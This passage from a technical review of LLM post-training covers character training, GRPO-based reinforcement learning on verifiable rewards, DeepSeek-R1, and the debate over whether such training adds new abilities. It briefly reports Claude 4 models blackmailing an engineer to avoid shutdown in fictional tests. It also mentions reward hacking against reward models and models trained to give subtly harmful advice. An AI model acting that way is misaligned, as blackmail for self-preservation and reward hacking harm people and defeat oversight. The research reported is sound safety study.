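| Llama, loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen, flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
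| Qwen, loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, original | 43.9 | 61.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma, flourishing | 44.5 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 56.0 |
| Gemma, loving | 46.6 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 56.6 |

Across the six trained versions, the average rises by about 0.2 points. Llama gets slightly worse, and the other two get slightly better.

Maiya and colleagues say that only the misleading persona changed capability notably, but their Qwen results don't fit that claim. Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA and gained almost 11 on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding. Both changes are far outside the margins of error. The drop in truthfulness is odd because the persona was built to tell hard truths. A possible explanation is that the tests compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers instead of having it write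 its own. Training that changes a model's preferred wording could move those probabilities without changing its knowledge or reasoning.

The misleading persona did much worse. Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 53.9, and its score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 59.2 to 41.9. The persona's constitution encouraged plausible but harmful advice, and many of its training answers were subtly wrong. Character training can evidently lower benchmark scores, but there is no evidence here that a better character raises them much.

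Later studies mostly agree. *More Than Just Style* (2026) reports three tests on each of eight personality-trained models, and 22 of the 24 scores changed by less than 1.2 points. Asking for a personality in the prompt lowered scores more. Scores on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, fell in all six cases, by up to 5.7 points. The mathematics results deserve less weight because Qwen 7B solved only about 15% of the problems while Llama 8B solved 87%, a gap large enough to suggest a problem with the test set-up.

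Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b first on synthetic documents about a constitution, then on example answers that followed it, and finally through reinforcement learning with another model as the judge. Scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, and IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell after the first stage but had nearly recovered by the end. The later stages also included mathematics and programming problems, which may explain the recovery better than the character training does.

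*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to teach character to a 3-billion-parameter model from the start of pretraining. This generally preserved the model's abilities.

All of these models are small by the standards of the leading labs. Most of the studies also started with models already trained as assistants, so they measured the effect of replacing one character with another, not what a base model gains from becoming an assistant. For Claude 3, Anthropic said only that many people found the model more engaging and that character training might be part of the reason. It published no scores comparing the model with and without the training.

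### Is a better personality a one-off gain?

People who doubt that character will drive much further progress often argue from diminishing returns. Turning base models into chatbots made them far more useful. Giving chatbots better personalities helped again, but much less. It is hard to say what a personality ten times better would be, but easy to imagine scaling up reinforcement learning until a model is far better at mathematics.

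One reply is that character training only seems nearly finished because its results are hard to measure. Personality has no test scores like those for mathematics, and a future assistant might adapt to each person's needs and way of thinking. But most of the improvement in such an assistant would come from greater intelligence and more knowledge of the person's life, which aren't part of character. The rest would come from adapting its manner to each person, which a single trained character allows only up to a point.

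Character training also matters because personality affects which model people want to use. Lambert recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying customers within about a day. But a model people prefer isn't necessarily a better one, since people can grow attached to a model that flatters them. Lambert notes that character training often looks more like a tool for keeping users than a safety measure, and Anthropic calls an excessive desire to be engaging a bad trait.

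The best evidence against the one-off view comes from long tasks in which a model uses tools and acts with little supervision. When Anthropic tested Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues traced this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. That training had been enough when people mostly chatted with models, but it didn't cover models that use tools.

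Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the test. Since the model only gave advice in that data, it can't simply have memorised the right action for the test.

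Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, found similar generalisation on some models. They wrote a constitution for an agent that avoids large gambles and trained four models on open-ended situations. When they changed the format of the test questions, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the original format chose it between 46% and 57% of the time. But on the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

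So character training probably isn't a one-off task, since it needs new work whenever models take on a new kind of job. It doesn't increase what a model is capable of doing, but it affects whether people can safely leave the model to do it, which a test like MMLU doesn't measure. The result isn't permanent either. When Khursheed and colleagues later rewarded their models for breaking the constitution's rules, the models learned to break them.

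Researchers outside the labs have barely begun to study character training. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists it among six "vastly underexplored" research questions and asks how it affects safety, trust and the spread of language models. Published constitutions aren't enough to answer this, because one lab may work hard to make its model follow a mediocre document while another barely follows an excellent one. Lambert points out that outsiders can't currently tell which labs do what they say.

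## How does reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards work?

RLHF and character training both rely on a contractor, a user or another model to judge an answer. RLVR replaces that judgment with a program, called a verifier, that checks the answer and usually gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from mathematics and one from programming. In the first, the model is asked to sum the prime numbers below 20. It works through the addition and puts its final answer in a box, and the verifier extracts that answer and checks that it equals 77. In the second, the model is asked to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the verifier tests the function with n = 0, 1 and 10. The verifier does not check the reasoning in either case, so the model can reach the answer by any route.

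### From o1 to R1

Researchers had been trying versions of this since 2022. Methods such as STaR and TRICE used known answers to teach models better reasoning, and VinePPO later trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0. According to Lambert's book, these efforts either remained small in scale or improved a model's mathematics and programming while weakening its other abilities. The earlier models may also have been too weak, since there are signs that this training only became practical with the leading models of about 2024.

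When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it published a graph (reproduced by Lambert) of the model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students. Accuracy rose as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning and as the model used more compute on each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 2024 AIME scores of 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o and 79.2% for the December version of o1.

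OpenAI did not publish its recipe. Two months later, Tülu 3 gave the method its name and used it as the last training stage. The team first planned to call it "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards", but chose "verifiable" because a program can also check tasks with many right answers, such as writing code or following precise instructions. They used ordinary PPO and rewarded correct answers, and the model kept its performance on a broad range of other tests.

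When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published a detailed account of the training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI described a similar model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day.

### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had designed as a cheaper alternative to PPO. A training step goes as follows:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same problem. Each complete attempt is a rollout.
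2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. An update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

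Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. This is crude, because a correct rollout may include a mistake that the model later corrected, and the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. The method relies on averaging over thousands of problems, where useful steps appear more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones.

In full, GRPO maximises the average over questions of

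(1/G) × Σᵢ min( wᵢ Aᵢ, clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀).

G is the number of rollouts in the group and Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i. The ratio wᵢ = p(aᵢ | q) / p_old(aᵢ | q) is the probability the model now assigns to the rollout divided by the probability it assigned when generating it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The last term is the KL penalty from RLHF. Many later recipes drop it, because there is no reward model to over-optimise and the model has to change a lot to learn to reason at length.

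The ratio is needed because generating rollouts takes a lot of compute and developers make several updates with each batch. DeepSeek collected 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 parts and updated the model after each part. By the sixteenth update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts, and clipping limits how far it can change based on them. If ε is 0.2, a correct rollout with an advantage of 1.73 contributes 1.73 to the sum when the ratio is 1 and 2.08 when the ratio is 1.2. It still contributes 2.08 at a ratio of 1.3, so making the rollout even more likely doesn't increase the sum. For a wrong rollout, reducing its probability no longer increases the sum once the ratio falls to 0.8.

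When all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from those attempts, and the compute used to generate them is wasted, so the problems have to suit the model's current ability. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups. With sixteen attempts per group, that falls to 44%. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong.

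PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer, so it doesn't need a group. Guo and colleagues argue that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later discard what it has written. They found that PPO did much worse than GRPO on competition mathematics with a common default setting, but almost as well after they tuned that setting. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less compute and less tuning.

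### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning. The prompt's only instruction was to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large training runs.

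The training took 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million rollouts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it further, to 86.7%.

The rollouts also grew much longer, although the reward gave no credit for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, and both length and accuracy jumped.

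DeepSeek says the self-checking emerged from reinforcement learning, but Wolfe's *GRPO++*, a review of the algorithm and its variants, describes a study that found many such passages in the base model's answers. The study also found that R1-Zero's answers with more self-checking were no more accurate, and that the base model does very badly without the right prompt format. Part of the improvement from 15.6% could therefore come from learning how to respond to the prompt, though that can hardly explain most of a 62-point gain.

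### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages.

1. It took several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and a language model rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
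3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again from the beginning.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. Verifiers scored the reasoning problems, and reward models scored general requests, but only in the last 400 steps, because longer training against the reward models led to reward hacking.

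The table gives scores after each stage. DeepSeek-V3 is the company's earlier chat model, which it made from the same base model with more conventional post-training.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
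| Codeforces rating (contest programming) | 1134 | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 on the AIME, but only about two points higher on MMLU and slightly lower on following instructions. It also improved only modestly in software engineering. DeepSeek explains that it did little reinforcement learning on these tasks because checking the answers took too long.

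R1-Zero was almost as good as R1 at mathematics and better at science. R1's longer training pipeline mainly made the model more usable, though it also greatly improved its contest programming.

Imitation also contributed more to R1's performance than the model's reputation suggests. Stage 3 started again from the base model and used no reinforcement learning, but the resulting model scored 78.1% on the AIME. The last round of reinforcement learning added only 1.7 points. An earlier model had learned to find the solutions through reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning on those solutions transferred most of that skill to the final model.

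The whole process was inexpensive by the standards of large models. Guo and colleagues put it at 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, excluding the training of the base model.

### Repairs to GRPO

Other researchers struggled to reproduce R1's results. According to Wolfe, plain GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, to 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for its own reinforcement learning on the same model. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached 50% with four changes to GRPO.

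The best-known change to GRPO is asymmetric clipping, or "clip higher". During plain GRPO, the model's choice of next token soon became almost certain. All the rollouts in a group then looked alike, and the model stopped producing new approaches. This was partly because of how clipping limits changes in probability. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping doesn't restrain its rise. As a result, unlikely tokens rise slowly even when they lead to correct answers, while likely ones can quickly become near-certain.

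Yu and colleagues kept the lower limit at 0.8 and raised the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28. This small change compounds because the limit applies again with each new batch of rollouts. A token whose probability rose as fast as the limit allowed would need about 22 batches to get from 1% to 50% under the old limit and about 16 under the new one. DeepSeek had loosened clipping much further, setting ε to 10 for the first round of reinforcement learning on R1. DeepSeek warned that a low value cuts off learning from many tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

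Dynamic sampling discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, then samples more problems until the batch is full. This takes extra rollouts, but each update then uses a full batch of useful comparisons. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on this method.

Another change removes a length bias. Plain GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each rollout, and then over rollouts. Suppose two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 1,000 tokens while the other has 10,000. Each token in the long rollout receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in the short one does, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Yu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the group instead.

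The fourth change is a length penalty that grows gradually. Yu and colleagues started it at about 12,000 tokens and increased it until the limit of 16,000, because a flat penalty for rollouts that hit the limit can punish sound reasoning that was simply cut off.

Wolfe describes several repairs from other groups:

- Dr. GRPO stops dividing by the standard deviation, which gives too much weight to problems that are very easy or very hard. With one correct rollout in eight, the division triples the advantages. With four in eight, it only doubles them.
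- Truncated importance sampling corrects for a mismatch between two pieces of software. Developers generate rollouts with one program and update the model with another, and the two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical parameters. The correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap.
- GSPO, which Alibaba used for Qwen 3, computes one ratio for the whole rollout instead of one for each token. This makes training steadier, especially for models that send each token through only some of their parameters.
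- CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, limits the weight of a clipped token but still lets the model learn from it. Plain clipping had been discarding rare words such as "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning.

The open model Olmo 3 combined most of DAPO's changes with the first two on this list and dropped the KL penalty.

It is unclear how much the choice of algorithm matters. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* argues that GRPO isn't special and that choices about batches and infrastructure often matter more than small changes to the formula. It is sceptical of most new reinforcement learning algorithms unless they beat the old one by roughly a factor of two, because better tuning can explain smaller gains. It also questions DAPO's claim to need half as many training steps as DeepSeek, since the amount of work in a step can vary widely. Open-Reasoner-Zero,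 another open project, matched DeepSeek's result on the same Qwen model using PPO and a reward for correctness alone.

The choice of problems probably matters at least as much. Moonshot measured each problem's difficulty by having a model attempt it ten times, and left out multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right in about two out of eight attempts. GRPO would give those lucky guesses an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had come from good reasoning. DeepSeek nevertheless used 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, so lucky guesses evidently don't ruin training when the other data is good.

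### A plain recipe

*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a simpler form of RLVR would work by leaving out all these repairs except asymmetric clipping. It used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, a reward for the right answer, and the same settings throughout training.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 15 days on 32 GPUs. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28% to 58% in their training curve, but their final results show a smaller gain, from 29.9% to 52.6%. Its average over nine mathematics tests rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. ProRL-V2, which started from the same model and used nine training stages with changing settings, averaged 53.1%. The same recipe, without any adjustment, raised a second model's average from 56.7% to 64.3%.

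Two plausible additions to the plain recipe made the results worse. With DAPO's penalty for long answers, accuracy on the AIME levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. Adding a verifier that rejected fewer correct answers too lowered this to 45%. In both cases the model stopped exploring early. The plain recipe shortened answers even without the penalty, from around 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000, so longer answers can't explain the gain in accuracy.

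The simpler recipe from He and colleagues did at least as well as ProRL-V2. They say it needed half as much compute, but this assumes that ProRL-V2 discarded half of its rollouts through dynamic sampling. If it discarded none, the two used about the same amount.

But this simple recipe relied on difficult preparation by others. DeepSeek had made the starting model by fine-tuning a small Qwen mathematics model on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, so it had already learned to reason by imitating a much larger model. The training problems and verifier came from DAPO, whose developers had rewritten the problems so that every answer was a whole number.

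It may also stop working sooner. *JustRL*, the ICLR Blogposts version of the same work, reports another 480 steps of training in which the average stayed between 54% and 55%. The researchers note that they tested only mathematics and very small models, and that other techniques might help beyond this point.

### What large runs need

A large run requires an enormous number of rollouts, and generating them usually takes far more compute than updating the model. Wolfe reports that Olmo 3's developers spent 5 to 14 times as much compute on generating rollouts as on updates. The run for a later version, Olmo 3.1 Think, took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs. According to Lockwood, Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,096 GPUs to generate rollouts and 768 to update the model.

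Rollouts have also become much slower as developers have moved from mathematics problems to tasks that involve tools. Lambert reproduces Microsoft's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median mathematics or science rollout took 7 minutes and one turn, compared with 51 minutes and 89 turns for web research and 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering.

DeepSeek alternated between generating rollouts and updating R1-Zero about 650 times in 198 hours, or 18 minutes per round. If every round had to wait 93 minutes for rollouts, the run would take six weeks instead of eight days. In practice it would take even longer, because a round isn't over until its slowest rollout finishes. Developers can avoid the wait by updating the model while slow rollouts are still running, but those rollouts then come partly from older versions of the model, and the training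 has to correct for that.

Companies now build their own software for reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) credits both the company's infrastructure and its training recipe with keeping performance rising through long runs. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* describes a newer Microsoft system for long reinforcement learning runs, which the company used with a three-trillion-parameter model. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes a system for models of the same size that runs on 10,000 accelerators and handles contexts of a million tokens. Monitoring models' reasoning takes additional compute, and Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate that it adds about 20% to the compute for the rollouts it covers.

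A reinforcement learning environment consists of a task, the tools for attempting it and a grader, and even a simple one can be laborious to build. For R1, DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two contest sites that don't publish their hidden tests, so it had a language model write programs to generate test inputs. It then used correct submissions to remove faulty tests, and kept the tests that caught wrong submissions. It also turned 8,000 real bug reports into tasks, each with the faulty code and a set of tests. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

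Microsoft's AI division called environments "the really big thing to happen this last year" in *Microsoft Build 2026*. The reward in a software engineering environment may still be a single 1 or 0, but the developer has to supply a working codebase, tools the model can use for hundreds of turns, and tests that a wrong solution won't pass.

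## Does reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards teach models anything new?

RLVR clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it adds new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it only brings out what the model learned in pretraining, the base model limits how far the gains can go, no matter how much more RLVR is done.

### Counting any success in k attempts

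Much of the argument depends on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each of them 2% of the time. After RLVR, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the trained model reaches only 50%, while the base model has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving each problem. The base model overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts.

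The trained model is far more useful to someone who needs an answer and can't check it, because the base model's few correct answers are mixed in with hundreds of wrong ones. Pass@k at large k instead estimates which problems a model can solve at least occasionally, but it can't show that a model will never solve a problem. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%.

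Researchers usually make n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

### The Tsinghua study

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in real models. It compared open models before and after RLVR, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It used six mathematics benchmarks, three programming benchmarks and two that combine mathematics with images.

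The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

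Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the decline in performance at 256 attempts came later. At 150 steps, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. A few models trained with other algorithms also matched or narrowly beat the base model at that point. The paper's claim that base models consistently do better when given many attempts is therefore a little too strong for its results.

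Yue and colleagues found that, unlike the models trained with RLVR, a Qwen model distilled from R1 by training on its solutions scored well above its base model at every k. They conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR doesn't. But R1 had itself learned through RLVR, so reinforcement learning may have contributed to what the smaller model learned.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

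A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models probably benefit more from luck because their answers vary more. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that DAPO training reduced the variety in Qwen2.5-32B's answers from the equivalent of about five equally common answers per problem to about two.

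In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of reasoning are correct. They had a small DeepSeek model judge the reasoning several times and checked some of its judgments by hand.

They tested the same pair of models. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as in the Tsinghua study. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which were too new to be in the base model's training data. The two models differed little on MATH-500, where the base model could already reason correctly to most answers, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

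Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the reasoning. On GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, the base model reasoned validly in at least one attempt on 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On the AIME, it did so on 5 of 6, and the trained model on 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain all of the base model's correct answers.

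Programming should be a better test, because code is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up in programming too, but Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench. The outcome probably depends on the training recipe as well as the method.

### Longer training

Nvidia's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) tested whether earlier runs had been too short and too narrow. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Nvidia kept a small KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training so that the model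 could keep moving away from its starting point.

In ProRL, accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL also reported that the trained model could solve puzzles its starting model could not, especially where the starting model had been weak.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, checked this with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version of the model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but it failed every attempt at 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 newly solved problems, 39 were outside mathematics.

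The effects of training can vary widely between puzzles. On hard graph-colouring problems, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on one attempt and its starting model 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. Wu and colleagues found that models lost more problems than they gained in all eight comparisons, though two models with 14 billion parameters lost only 23 each.

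Guessing can distort some of these comparisons. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Random guessing would find nearly every AIME answer in that many attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare verifier errors can matter with this many attempts.

Training for longer didn't solve the problem either. Nvidia's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of training steps, and that performance then stalled or began to fall.

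### Learning and forgetting in the same run

Several studies from 2026 suggest that both sides are partly right, because a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some from a benchmark kept out of training. A larger number changed from solvable to unsolved, so the gains didn't show in the overall pass@256. When the researchers trained only on problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is some of the best evidence that RLVR can teach a model to solve problems that its base model can't.

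*Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that after ordinary GRPO training, models could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%. A modified version, designed to make performance less sensitive to small changes in the network's parameters, lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. The net loss therefore seems to be a fault of common training recipes that developers can at least partly fix.

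Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, which helps explain the losses. At the 2% success rate in the opening example, that happens in 85% of groups of eight. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same network and can remove the rare solution before training has reinforced it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the problems at risk were those the base model rarely solves, and proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them.

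*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training on hard problems can extend the range of problems a model can solve but makes it forget easier ones. The forgetting is severe in areas where the model has trained heavily and slight elsewhere. This would explain why some researchers see pass@k rise on unfamiliar tasks while others see it fall on standard mathematics.

Other recent work supports the view that RLVR mostly improves reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model could solve every one within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. But these problems are easy, and the researchers also found modest real improvement when they trained for much longer. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026)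 found that training changed models' final outputs without reshaping how they internally represented arithmetic errors.

The clearest case of RLVR teaching a model something new comes from synthetic problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* tested a model on families of problems designed to require strategies it hadn't learned. Training in stages raised the model's pass rate on one family to 100%. On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, however, most of the measured gain comes from greater reliability.

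### Why random rewards raised scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) raised doubts about whether the reward mattered at all. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the correct reward with increasingly poor ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
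| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carried no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Most Llama and OLMo models barely improved or got worse with the same random rewards.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to something Qwen did before the training. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then predicted the output, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. The researchers got much of the same benefit without any training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

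It is less obvious why random rewards should favour code. On average, they make an attempt more likely as often as less likely, so the updates should cancel out. Clipping upsets this balance because it favours tokens that are already likely, so the model may drift towards whatever it already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, although individual runs still improved or worsened by chance. They proposed the clipping explanation as a hypothesis in 2025 and made it their main explanation in a February 2026 revision.

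Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal, and find that clipping mainly makes the model's outputs more predictable, which doesn't reliably improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so these gains may not be limited to Qwen2.5-Math.

Contamination is another possible cause. If MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data, almost any training might help the model recall the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the benchmark's problems after seeing the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

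*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and reversing the correct rewards made performance collapse. With correct rewards, Qwen did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Shao and colleagues also found a clear advantage for correct rewards on the 2025 AIME, which was newer than their models. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

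*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The results on new problems matter most for the wider argument, because they show that correct rewards do something random ones can't, even if much of the gain on an old benchmark comes from habit or memory.

### Weak baselines and small tests

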